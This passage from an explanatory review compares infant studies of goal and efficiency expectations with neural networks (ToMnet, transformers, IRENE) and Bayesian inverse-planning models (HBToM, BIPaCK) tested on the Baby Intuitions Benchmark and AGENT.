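Newborns have barely seen anyone act, and researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, so both could provide evidence about what an observer expects before watching agents. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which newborns preferred to look at events where one object seemed to cause another to move. In another study, chicks raised under controlled conditions preferred to imprint on objects that had taken part in causal events. Imprinting is how a young bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life, usually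 its mother.

An animal can have these preferences for certain kinds of motion without expecting anything to pursue a goal. A chick drawn to things that move by themselves will usually end up following its mother, whether or not it has any idea what she wants. Liu and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had shown a newborn of any species attributing causal powers to an agent, which is less demanding than attributing a goal.

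An early preference could still help infants learn about goals quickly by directing their attention to agents. Liu and colleagues mention a computer model that starts with only a basic ability to detect things that move other things and uses it to learn what hands look like and where people are looking. If infants learn similarly, they may be born with a tendency to watch agents and acquire their expectations about goals from what they see.

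### How reliable the evidence is

Most groups in these experiments had 12 to 30 infants, and many others dropped out. Of the 47 infants who began the sticky-mittens study, 17 cried too much to finish. Several important comparisons only just reached significance, including those between mittens and watching (p = 0.03) and between the two barrier positions in Skerry and colleagues' study (p = 0.045). Real effects tested with large enough samples should usually produce smaller p-values than these. The evidence comes largely from two research groups with opposing views, Woodward's and Spelke's, though both have found the mittens effect.

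In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants preferred a character that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it back down. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, repeated the test in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 infants aged about 5 to 10 months. Of those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49% chose the helper, which is no different from chance. This result removes much of the support that the original experiment seemed to give to the idea that infants attribute goals. It does not show that they fail to do so, because they might understand that the climber wants to reach the top without caring who helps it.

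Another ManyBabies project tests whether toddlers aged 18 to 27 months anticipate an agent's action from what the agent knows. The result cannot show whether this ability is innate, because children of that age have had well over a year to learn from watching people. The prereaching experiments would be better ones to replicate on a large scale, especially the one in which a ball lights up when touched.

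Such a replication could also begin to test whether all humans share these expectations. Liu and colleagues tested all their infants in one Harvard laboratory, Gerson and Woodward recruited around Washington, DC, and Woo recruited around Boston and through a website for volunteers. Liu and Sun tested infants in China, but those infants were 13 months old and had already had a year to learn from other people.

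## Neural networks trained on agent-understanding tasks

Researchers can choose all of a neural network's training data, whereas psychologists cannot keep infants from watching people. A neural network is a program controlled by many numbers, called weights, which start at random values and change gradually during training to reduce the program's errors. If a network acquires an expectation about agents this way, its training data and a general learning method are enough to produce that expectation. Infants might still acquire it differently, since they see other things and may start with more structure. A network's failure to acquire the expectation is less informative, because a network with a different design or more data might succeed.

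### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet, which became the model for several later ones. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. ToMnet predicts what simulated agents will do in small grid-world mazes. It has three parts:

1. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total is a summary of what this agent is like.
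2. The mental state net combines that summary with what the agent has done so far in the current maze.
3. The prediction net uses both results and the current scene to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

During training, the network gets a few episodes from each of many agents and must predict what each will do next. It learns how to learn about an unfamiliar agent, which researchers call meta-learning. The trained weights capture what the agents have in common, and the summary captures how one agent differs. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the summary to a posterior, an observer's beliefs after seeing the evidence. They tested this comparison on agents that chose moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian answer for the kind of agent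 it had trained on, and were worse for other kinds.

In the experiment on goals, each maze held four objects. An agent received a reward that depended on which object it took, lost 0.01 for each step, and always planned the best route. Before receiving any observations of a new agent, ToMnet predicted that the agent would move out of corners and would take an object if only one was within reach. Its predictions improved with more observations.

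Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, so these agents usually took the closest object. ToMnet could often distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single path. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted with less certainty that it would seek that object again. Ten-month-olds similarly infer how much an agent values a goal from the barriers it will jump.

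However, ToMnet did not have to solve the problem of the ball and the bear. Every agent in its training wanted an object, and the objects lay in different places in each maze, so expecting agents to go to the same place would have produced constant errors. ToMnet also needed an estimated 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old (Jara-Ettinger, cited in Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*). An infant would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to see that many in six months. The comparison is rough, since ToMnet also had to learn from scratch what walls and objects are.

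Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on agents that could see only the squares around them, in mazes where objects sometimes changed places out of the agents' sight. ToMnet then passed a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on the same kind of scene it had trained on. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that such a test makes it hard to measure how abstract a network's knowledge is. Their benchmark tests networks on new combinations of elements from the training videos. A similar benchmark, AGENT, came out the same year.

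BIB's videos show simple shapes, without eyes or limbs, moving around a grid seen from above. Each episode follows the violation-of-expectation method, with eight familiarization trials and then a test with two possible endings.

| Task | Familiarization trials | More surprising ending | Less surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | An agent goes to the same one of two objects, which keep roughly the same places | After the objects swap, it goes to the other object in the old place | It goes to the same object in the new place |
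| Multi-agent | An agent goes to the same one of two objects, which lie in varying places | The same agent goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | As in the multi-agent task | The agent goes to the other object although its usual one is within reach | It goes to the other object because walls surround its usual one |
| Efficient agent | An agent takes the shortest path around a barrier to an object | With the barrier moved or removed, it takes a longer path than it needs | It takes the shortest path |
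| Inefficient agent | One agent goes around a barrier, and another takes the same path with no barrier there | The agent that had been efficient takes a wasteful path | The agent that had been inefficient takes a wasteful path |
| Instrumental action | An agent uses a key to remove a green barrier and then goes to an object | It fetches the key when it does not need it | It goes straight to the object, or fetches the key when it does need it |

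Before the test, a network can train on 28,000 background episodes of four kinds. In 10,000 of them, an agent moves to a single object. In another 10,000, two objects lie very close to the agent, in varying positions, and it keeps choosing the same one. In 4,000, a new agent replaces the first one partway through. In the last 4,000, an agent shut in by a green barrier uses a key to get out. To pass the preference task, a network has to combine what it learned about crossing the grid and about choosing between nearby objects.

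The background episodes contain only expected endings, so a network cannot simply learn to sort good endings from bad ones. It trains by predicting what happens next, and Gandhi and colleagues score it in three steps:

1. For each frame of a test video, measure the difference between the network's prediction and what happened.
2. Take the largest of these errors as the network's surprise at the video.
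3. Count the pair as correct if the surprise is greater for the ending that ought to be more surprising.

Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of pairs that a network gets right, and chance is 50%. A score far below 50% means that the network consistently makes the opposite prediction. The score doesn't reflect how much the two errors differ, so a network can score 100% with tiny differences if they always go in the right direction. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) notes about similar tests of physics, the method assumes that a network that has captured the real principles will predict plausible videos better than implausible ones. A video that is harder to predict for some unrelated reason can distort the comparison.

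### What eleven-month-olds expected

Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over video calls. Their main experiment tested 58 infants in 288 sessions, about 48 for each of the six tasks. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object in the preference task (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a wasteful path (p = 0.008). Their looking times showed no reliable difference on the remaining four tasks.

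The effect for object goals also appeared in an earlier experiment with 26 infants (p = 0.040). That experiment's printed test statistic and p-value for efficiency do not match, so the larger experiment is better evidence on efficiency. The object-goal result is only just significant, but it appeared in two experiments, in displays with no hands or faces.

The four null results may have more to do with the videos than with what infants know. In the multi-agent task, infants looked slightly longer at the ending with the new agent (p = 0.071), perhaps because they had never seen that agent before. Buresh and Woodward avoided this problem by showing the new person in both endings. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls also changed at the test, so infants may have thought the agent was in a different place. Infants of about this age do not always carry a person's goal over to a new room.

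In the instrumental task, infants may not have understood how a triangular "key" could make a barrier vanish. Earlier studies had used familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or had let infants try the tool themselves.

In the infants' version of the inefficient-agent task, an agent that had previously taken needless detours took either a short or a wasteful path in the test. Infants did not look reliably longer at the wasteful path (p = 0.119), and their reaction did not differ reliably from their reaction to the efficient agent (p = 0.484). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even of an agent that has been inefficient, as Liu and Spelke had proposed. The data are consistent with this conclusion, but equally consistent with a weaker expectation or none.

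BIB's "right answers" therefore go beyond what these infants showed. They are based on experiments with other infants, some of them older, who usually watched people or puppets. A network that scored 100% on all six tasks would outperform every group of infants tested on the same videos.

### How the networks scored

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two use behavioural cloning (BC), which means they predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP processes the frames of the familiarization trials separately, while BC-RNN processes them as a sequence. The third network, Video-RNN, predicts the next frame.

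The next three networks use transformers, which weigh each part of the input by its relevance to the other parts, a process called attention. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) describes a video transformer that predicts both the next picture and the agent's next position. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces the Intuitive Reasoning Network (IRENE), which takes as input a list of the things in each scene rather than a picture. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained at New York University (NYU) on BIB's background episodes and twelve further tasks.

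The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | NYU transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| Efficient agent: old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 98.3 (both versions) | 98.1 | 96.0 |
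| Efficient agent: equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | – | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | – | 78.4 | 97.9 |
| Instrumental: irrelevant barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | – | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | – | 83.5 | 21.4 |
| Instrumental: average | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 92.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

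Hein and Diepold scored their network by its average error over the whole test video, which gave better results on most tasks than using the largest error. With the largest error, its instrumental average falls from 92.6% to 84.7%, though its preference score hardly changes (80.8%). A Bayesian model with built-in expectations about agents scores above 95% on every task.

### Efficiency came from the data

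Every network scored above 92% on both efficiency tests, although none had a built-in rule that agents take short paths. They learned this from background episodes in which every agent moved efficiently. Expecting agents to go straight to the object would not have been enough, because in some tests a barrier in a new position still forced the agent to take a curved path. The networks also passed when the wasteful path took no longer than the efficient one, so they were not just reacting to the length of the video.

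The networks show that an expectation of efficient paths can in principle be learned, so it does not have to be innate. Prereaching infants may have learned to expect efficient reaches by watching people.

The networks had much tidier evidence than infants do, though. The agents in their training data never dawdled or took a wrong turn, and usually had only one object to approach. The networks may also have learned something narrower than what infants know. BIB measures efficiency by path length, whereas Scott and Baillargeon's 16-month-olds also seemed to expect a woman to avoid lifting a cover unnecessarily.

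### Seeing objects is not enough to expect object goals

The preference task produced the widest range of scores. BC-MLP scored 26.3%, which means it usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place. BC-RNN and Video-RNN had no consistent expectation. All three had trained on 10,000 episodes in which an agent chose the same nearby object wherever it lay. They learned to predict those choices, though BC-RNN did so less well. None of them generalized to objects that were farther away.

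IRENE scored only 48.5%, even though it does not have to pick objects out of a picture. Its input lists each thing's type, colour, shape and position, along with spatial relations such as which things are next to each other, and marks which shape is the agent. An observer can therefore represent objects well without expecting goals to be about them.

The video transformer scored 82.1% using only pictures, and the NYU transformer scored 73.7%. Li and colleagues credit attention, which can relate elements of a scene to each other. But IRENE also contains a transformer, so attention alone cannot explain the difference.

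How the networks use the familiarization trials may matter more. IRENE and the three earlier networks condense all eight trials into a single summary before combining it with the test scene. The video transformer and the NYU transformer can directly compare the test scene with details of a familiarization trial. A summary made in advance may leave out which object the agent chose. This explanation fits all six scores, but the networks also differ in many other ways.

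Hein and Diepold removed small patches of the familiarization scene one at a time to find which details their network relied on. In 52.6% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, when the agent reaches its object. The network did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with eight, as expected from the example of the ball and the bear.

### One agent's preference or another's

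On the multi-agent task, every network except IRENE scored about 50%. The video transformer sometimes even confused the agents. In 27.9% of cases, its predicted picture showed the familiar agent although the input showed the new one.

IRENE scored 74.9% on the multi-agent task, and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can tie preferences to particular agents. Oddly, it still failed the preference task. One possible reason is that the objects in the preference task keep roughly the same places, so the familiarization trials fit a place goal as well as an object goal. In the multi-agent task, the objects move around, so only an object goal fits. IRENE may need unambiguous evidence, as Woo's three-month-olds did.

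Another of Bortoletto and colleagues' results casts doubt on this. When they gave IRENE only the relations between neighbouring things, its multi-agent score rose to 98.2%, but its score on the old-path efficiency test fell to 31.7%. A network that had become worse at recognising efficient paths is unlikely to have become better at inferring preferences. Its multi-agent score may partly reflect some other difference between the familiar and the new agent. That score is also fragile, falling to about 50% when they replaced the transformer with an older kind of sequence network, and when they left out the background episodes with nearby objects or those with a change of agent.

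### When a failing score resembles infants

The video transformer failed the inefficient-agent task, scoring 29.5%. Under BIB's scoring, a wasteful path should be more surprising from an agent that has been efficient, but in about 70% of pairs the network's error was larger for the agent that had been inefficient. Hein and Diepold found that the average errors for the two agents were almost equal. The network's early layers responded differently to the two agents, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the later layers. In effect, the network expected both agents to be efficient. Its slightly larger error for the inefficient agent probably arose because the training videos contained no such agents.

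Hein and Diepold argue that the low score is closer to infants' behaviour than a high score would be, because Stojnić and colleagues concluded that infants also expect both agents to act efficiently. Bortoletto and colleagues, however, say that IRENE, which scored 85.7%, comes closest to infants on this task. The infants' data are too weak to decide between these claims. The low score is still informative because it shows that a network can fail BIB by expecting agents in general to act efficiently, as some psychologists think infants do.

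Even Gandhi's and Stojnić's teams, which share several members, describe the 2021 networks differently. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the networks too readily expected efficiency from agents that had behaved inefficiently. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks expected efficiency only from agents that had already shown it. The teams used different comparisons. One was between two agents taking a wasteful path, and the other was between an inefficient agent's short path and its wasteful one.

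Stojnić and colleagues also measured the overall distance between each network's surprise and infants' looking times across the six tasks, on a standardized scale. The distances were 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. An imaginary observer equally surprised by every ending would have been closer to infants than any of the networks, at 0.143. This shows how little the networks resembled infants, but infants' average preferences were small, so a network that confidently gave BIB's right answer on every task would also have been far from them.

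### Shortcuts

The networks sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reason. On the preference task, BC-RNN and Video-RNN predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had chosen before. Predicting the closer object is correct about half the time, because the preferred object is equally likely to be the closer or the farther one.

A network can pass the inaccessible-goal task without learning what the agent prefers. Suppose it has learned only that agents go to objects and that walls stop them. If the agent can reach just one object, the network predicts that object with near certainty, and its surprise is close to 0 bits. If the agent can reach two, the network gives each a probability of one half, and its surprise at either choice is 1 bit. The network passes every pair because its surprise is higher when the agent can reach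 both objects.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest this explanation for Video-RNN. The video transformer did learn something about preferences, but its predictions were also more spread out when both objects were within reach. Their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.47, compared with 1.10 when only one object was accessible.

In the instrumental task, a network that always expects the agent to go straight to the object is right whenever there is no barrier or the barrier is irrelevant. Only trials with a blocking barrier can reveal this shortcut, and all three of the 2021 networks did worse on them than on trials without a barrier. IRENE did much better with a blocking barrier (83.5%) but worse without one (78.4%). When Bortoletto and colleagues left the key episodes out of its training, IRENE's average on the instrumental task rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. It improved on the two versions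 where the shortcut works, but its implied score with a blocking barrier fell to about 64%.

Despite its high average, the video transformer also failed to learn how the key works. In the background episodes, the key always lies next to the agent, so fetching it is the agent's first step. In the test, the network predicted in 47% of cases that the agent's first step would land on the key, although the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end of the video even if nobody had used the key, because in training the barrier had always disappeared by then.

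The NYU transformer made a similar mistake and scored 21.4% with a blocking barrier. It predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had linked the fading to the number of frames that had passed. This worked in training, where the key was close, but in the test the agent had farther to go.

As with the ball and the bear, the hypotheses "the key opens the barrier" and "the barrier fades after a while" fit the training videos equally well. The networks' inductive bias often favours timing and distance over goals and causes. Researchers could change the data so that the shortcuts fail, for example by putting the key at different distances during training. Hein and Diepold suggest letting networks interact with a more varied world, as infants do, or combining them with a model with built-in expectations about agents.

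### Agency, affiliation, belief and helping

BIB's agents act alone and can see everything. Li and colleagues added eight tasks in which several agents interact or a wall may block an agent's view. Each task has 1,000 pairs of videos, so a model that guesses at random would rarely score more than about three percentage points away from 50%.

| Task | What an observer should expect | NYU transformer |
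|---|---|---|
| Approach: social | An agent copies the movements of an agent it has approached before | 38.6% |
| Approach: instrumental | Copying is less expected when the same movement could also be a way to reach an object | 50.2% |
| Object goal: agent | A shape that starts moving by itself keeps going to the same object when the objects swap places | 40.8% |
| Object goal: object | A shape that a spinner knocks into motion has no such goal | 53.5% |
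| True belief | An agent that saw an object move to another room looks for it there | 97.5% |
| False belief | An agent that did not see the move looks in the old room | 2.4% |
| Helping | An agent approaches one that removed a barrier for it rather than a bystander | 60.7% |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander rather than one that blocked its way | 58.3% |

The two belief scores add up to almost exactly 100% because the network nearly always predicted that the agent would go where the object really was, whether or not the agent could know this. Its 97.5% on true belief is therefore no evidence that it understood beliefs. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may ignore what the agent believes, or may not have learned that grey walls block the agent's view. ToMnet passed its own false-belief test, but its training included agents with a limited view and objects that moved out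 of their sight.

The object-goal scores cast more doubt on the claim that transformers acquire infant-like expectations. The same network scored 73.7% on BIB's preference task, where an agent should also follow its object to a new place. In the new version, a grey square hides the start of the movement at the test, and the network scored 40.8%, leaning towards the wrong answer. What it learned from BIB apparently depended on how BIB's videos look. The network also didn't clearly distinguish a shape that moves itself from one moved by something else, a distinction 12-month-olds sometimes make.

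The scores for helping and hindering are above chance but low. In one hindering video, the network correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander, but it drew the agent coming from the wrong side. In the training videos of hindering, the main agent had always started near the top of the grid.

The right answer is less certain for these two tasks than for the others. Li and colleagues base it partly on the finding that infants prefer helpers, which 37 laboratories later failed to replicate.

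### Trained networks after 2024

No BIB scores for trained networks appear to have been published since 2024, so the table covers small, specialized networks up to that year. Later work has mostly used other tests and studied belief or cooperation. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a network that learned only to infer what someone believes, but could then to some extent infer what one person thinks another believes.

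Learning about beliefs can help a network predict actions, but the known benefit is small. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compares two versions of a network, one of which also had to predict the agent's beliefs. That version's largest advantage in accuracy was 1.9 percentage points (69.5% against 67.6%), after 750 training examples.

Other researchers give the network each agent's goal during training. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns to recognize a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The researchers choose the list of intentions, and the game supplies the correct labels. A network trained this way does not have to discover what kinds of goals agents have, which is the hard part of the preference task.

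In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) also use labels. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks, and the pedestrian's beliefs from those ten and five recent walks. It then combines both estimates with the current path to predict where the pedestrian is going.

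This design lets a user change one estimate and see how the predictions change. If the user replaces a preference for classes with one for food, the predicted destinations shift towards places to eat. The belief estimate is much less useful. The network was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian believed were closed, and a version without beliefs predicted destinations about as well.

Doering and colleagues compared the network with inverse planning, which infers a goal by finding the goal that would have led a planner to the observed actions. Their planner combined how often the pedestrian had visited each place with the assumption that people take nearly the shortest path, as the simulated pedestrians did.

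| Share of the path seen | Network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Halfway along the path, the network was slightly more accurate, because the path still fitted many destinations and past habits mattered more. By the end, the planner was much more accurate, scoring 67.7% with 90% of the path visible. Part of that gap is an artefact of the network averaging over the whole path, which gives the final position little weight. The rest comes from the planner's assumption that people walk efficiently, which was true of these pedestrians and which the network had to learn from 2,040 walks.

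## Models with the expectations built in

Programmers wrote the assumption that pedestrians walk efficiently into Doering and colleagues' planner, so it did not have to learn this. They can also build in other expectations, such as that agents want objects or that each agent has its own preferences. Researchers can use such a model to test whether a set of expectations is enough to solve a task, but not to find out where infants get their expectations.

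### Running a planner backwards

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal. Baker and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Describe the surroundings, including where the agent can be, which moves it can make from each place and what each move costs. In their mazes, a step north, south, east or west costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep going.
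2. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
3. For each goal, work out the cheapest route from every place the agent visited, and from this how probable each of its moves was.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the moves together, multiply the result by the goal's prior, and rescale so that all the goals' probabilities add up to one.

This turns the teleological stance into a calculation. Like Gergely and colleagues, Baker and colleagues leave out beliefs, so the agent's action depends only on its goal and its surroundings. In effect, they assume the agent knows where everything is.

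Step 3 needs a rule that converts costs into probabilities. If the observer assumed that agents always make the best move, a single misstep would rule out the agent's true goal for good. Most models therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, which makes better moves exponentially more likely without making worse ones impossible:

P(move | place, goal) = exp(β × Q) / (sum of exp(β × Q) over all available moves)

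Q, the value of a move, is minus the total cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that begins with that move. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. Every move is equally likely when β is 0, and the agent almost always makes a best move when β is large. Each extra unit of cost makes a move less likely, relative to the alternatives, by a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1.

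The value of β is meaningful only relative to a unit of cost. If a programmer halves the size of the grid squares and still assigns each step a cost of 1, the same detour adds twice as many steps, and an observer with the same β draws a more confident conclusion from the same walk.

### Two goals and four steps

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move north, south, east or west. Goal A lies five squares east and five north of its starting point, so it is ten steps away. Goal B lies four squares west and four north, eight steps away. The agent takes two steps north and then two steps east.

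All four steps brought the agent closer to A, which is now six steps away. If it finishes at A, it will have wasted no steps. The steps north also brought it closer to B, but the steps east took it away again, so B is still eight steps away. If the agent finishes at B, it will have taken twelve steps when it needed only eight, wasting four.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the four wasted steps make the path less likely by a factor of e^(4β) if the goal is B than if it is A. This holds when the sums in the formula's denominator are equal for the two goals. They are equal here because, for each goal, two of the four moves at each step lead closer and two lead away, but walls or a different layout could make them differ. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−4β)).

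| β | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

So β measures how strongly the observer expects efficiency. An observer with β = 0.1 would need to see 40 wasted steps to become as confident as an observer with β = 1 becomes after four. The choice of β can also decide whether the path outweighs the prior. If both observers had started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of B, then after four wasted steps the one with β = 1 would favour A by 6 to 1, and the one with β = 0.1 would still favour B by 6 to 1.

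### The parts of HBToM

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, HBToM, that estimates β for each agent instead of fixing it in advance. It estimates both β and the agent's preferences by carrying what it has inferred from one trial over to the next. The table lists the model's parts, the expectation each one encodes, and the task in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) that depends most on it. Accuracy is pairwise, with chance at 50%.

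| Expectation | Part of HBToM | BIB task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals are objects | The list of possible goals contains only objects | Preference | 99.7% |
| Preferences belong to one agent | Each agent has its own vector of preferences, with a probability for each object | Multi-agent | 99.2% |
| Agents don't pursue what they can't reach | The model removes unreachable objects and rescales the other probabilities | Inaccessible goal | 99.7% |
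| Agents act efficiently | A planner finds the cheapest route | Efficient agent | 94.9% (old path), 97.2% (equal time) |
| Some agents are more efficient than others | Each agent has its own β | Inefficient agent | 96.6% |
| Agents take intermediate steps | The planner can pick up a key and use it on a lock | Instrumental action | 97.0% to 99.7% |

With the ball and the bear, HBToM initially gives each toy a probability of one half. After one trip to the ball, the ball's probability is about 2/3, and after eight it is about 9/10, as under Laplace's rule. Swapping the toys does not change these probabilities, because the model does not include places among the possible goals. It therefore gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent will cross to the ball, whereas the observer who merely favoured objects by 9 to 1 reached only 0.82.

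If a new agent appears, the model returns to equal probabilities. If some objects are out of reach, it divides their probability among the rest in proportion to their own probabilities. For example, an agent that chooses among three objects with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 should choose the second with a probability of 0.67 when it can't reach the first.

HBToM's estimate of an agent's preferences does not change when the agent goes to the only object it can reach. Luo and Baillargeon explained infants' behaviour in the same way. HBToM would therefore make no prediction about Hernik and Southgate's block, whereas infants did have an expectation if they had seen the block make a necessary detour.

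The model estimates an agent's efficiency by comparing five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent wanders, the estimate falls and its next wasteful path is less surprising. BIB counts this as correct, but infants may not do the same. Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds saw a ball jump needlessly, but again expected it to act efficiently when a barrier fell in its way for the first time. HBToM's estimate for that ball would stay low, because β belongs to the agent and not to the setting.

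The model judges a test video by three measures of surprise:

1. How far the probabilities of the goals shift during the video.
2. How far the estimate of β shifts.
3. How improbable the agent's moves are, given everything it did before.

It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so one strong surprise makes the whole video implausible.

HBToM's lead over the best trained networks is largest on the preference and multi-agent tasks, but several networks scored a few points higher than HBToM on the efficiency tests. So for BIB's simple paths, building in the expectation of efficiency gave no advantage over learning it from examples of efficient agents.

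### What the high scores leave open

HBToM takes its input from files that list what each thing is and where it is, not from video. Zhi-Xuan's team simplified these files further by moving everything onto a grid, straightening zigzags into diagonals and cutting the frames in which a barrier gradually fades. The fading barrier had misled two of the networks, so HBToM's scores on the instrumental task are not directly comparable with the networks' scores.

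Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a variant of the model, which converts 3D scenes into symbols, performed similarly on another version of the benchmark, but they give no figures. They also suggest that programs that reconstruct a scene from an image could let the model handle noisy pictures. IRENE provides better evidence that the input does not explain everything, because it also received a list of things instead of pictures and still failed the preference task.

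Another objection concerns how the model was tuned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated 220 episodes resembling BIB's tests, including implausible endings, and used them to set how much the first two measures of surprise should count. They explain that BIB's own training episodes, which the networks learned from, contain no implausible endings to tune the model on.

The tuning set four numbers, and the researchers chose two more by hand for the third measure. Six numbers can't encode much knowledge about agents. They affect the result only when the three measures disagree about which video in a pair is more surprising, because any sensible weights would give the same answer when the measures agree. It is unknown how often the measures disagreed, and therefore how much the tuning helped.

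The paper's most important gap is the lack of an ablation, a test that removes one part of the model at a time to see which scores fall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the model's prior knowledge as a whole. They planned to test the measures of surprise separately and predicted that none would be enough alone. For example, a shift in the probabilities of the goals cannot reveal a wasteful path when there is only one goal. But that test would not show which expectation about agents accounts for the model's scores.

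A better test would add places to the list of goals. In the preference task, places fit the familiarization trials about as well as objects do, so if the model gave both kinds of goal equal weight, its score should fall to about 50%. That drop would show that the high score depends on excluding place goals and not on Bayesian inference in general.

The designers of BIB and HBToM also drew on the same infant experiments. The near-perfect scores therefore show that these expectations, together with an accurate description of the grid, are enough to produce the answers scored as correct on BIB. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such models take more work to build than trained networks, and that the work increases as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

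### A comparison with equal information

The benchmark AGENT allows a fairer comparison between built-in and learned expectations. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, gave a Bayesian model and a neural network the same exact descriptions of each scene. The benchmark consists of 3D animations in which an agent jumps over walls, climbs ramps and crosses gaps. It has four scenarios, each based on infant experiments:

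- **Goal preferences:** an agent that has chosen one object should choose it again, even if the objects swap places.
- **Action efficiency:** an agent should take a shorter path when an obstacle disappears or shrinks, or when a door opens in it.
- **Unobserved constraints:** if an agent jumps behind a screen, there should be something there that made the jump necessary.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs:** an agent should prefer the object for which it has overcome the harder obstacle.

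The Bayesian model, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects move. It represents obstacles as boxes and everything else as spheres. It then estimates how much the agent values each object and the cost to the agent of applying force. A planner finds the path with the greatest reward minus cost, as in the naive utility calculus. The farther the agent's actual path is from the predicted one, the more surprising the video. Shu and colleagues built in the assumption that all goals are objects.

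The network, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet by representing the agent, the objects and the obstacles as connected points. It learns to predict the agent's path by training on 1,920 trials with expected endings. BIPaCK uses the same trials to estimate its costs and physical quantities.

Shu and colleagues tested both models after training them on every kind of trial, and then tested them on kinds of trial left out of training. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. The human figures are for individual adults. The average ratings of several adults were right on every pair tested.

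| Training | Observer | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adults | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| All kinds of trial | BIPaCK | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| All kinds of trial | ToMnet-G | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| One type of trial left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| One type of trial left out | ToMnet-G | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
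| One scenario left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |
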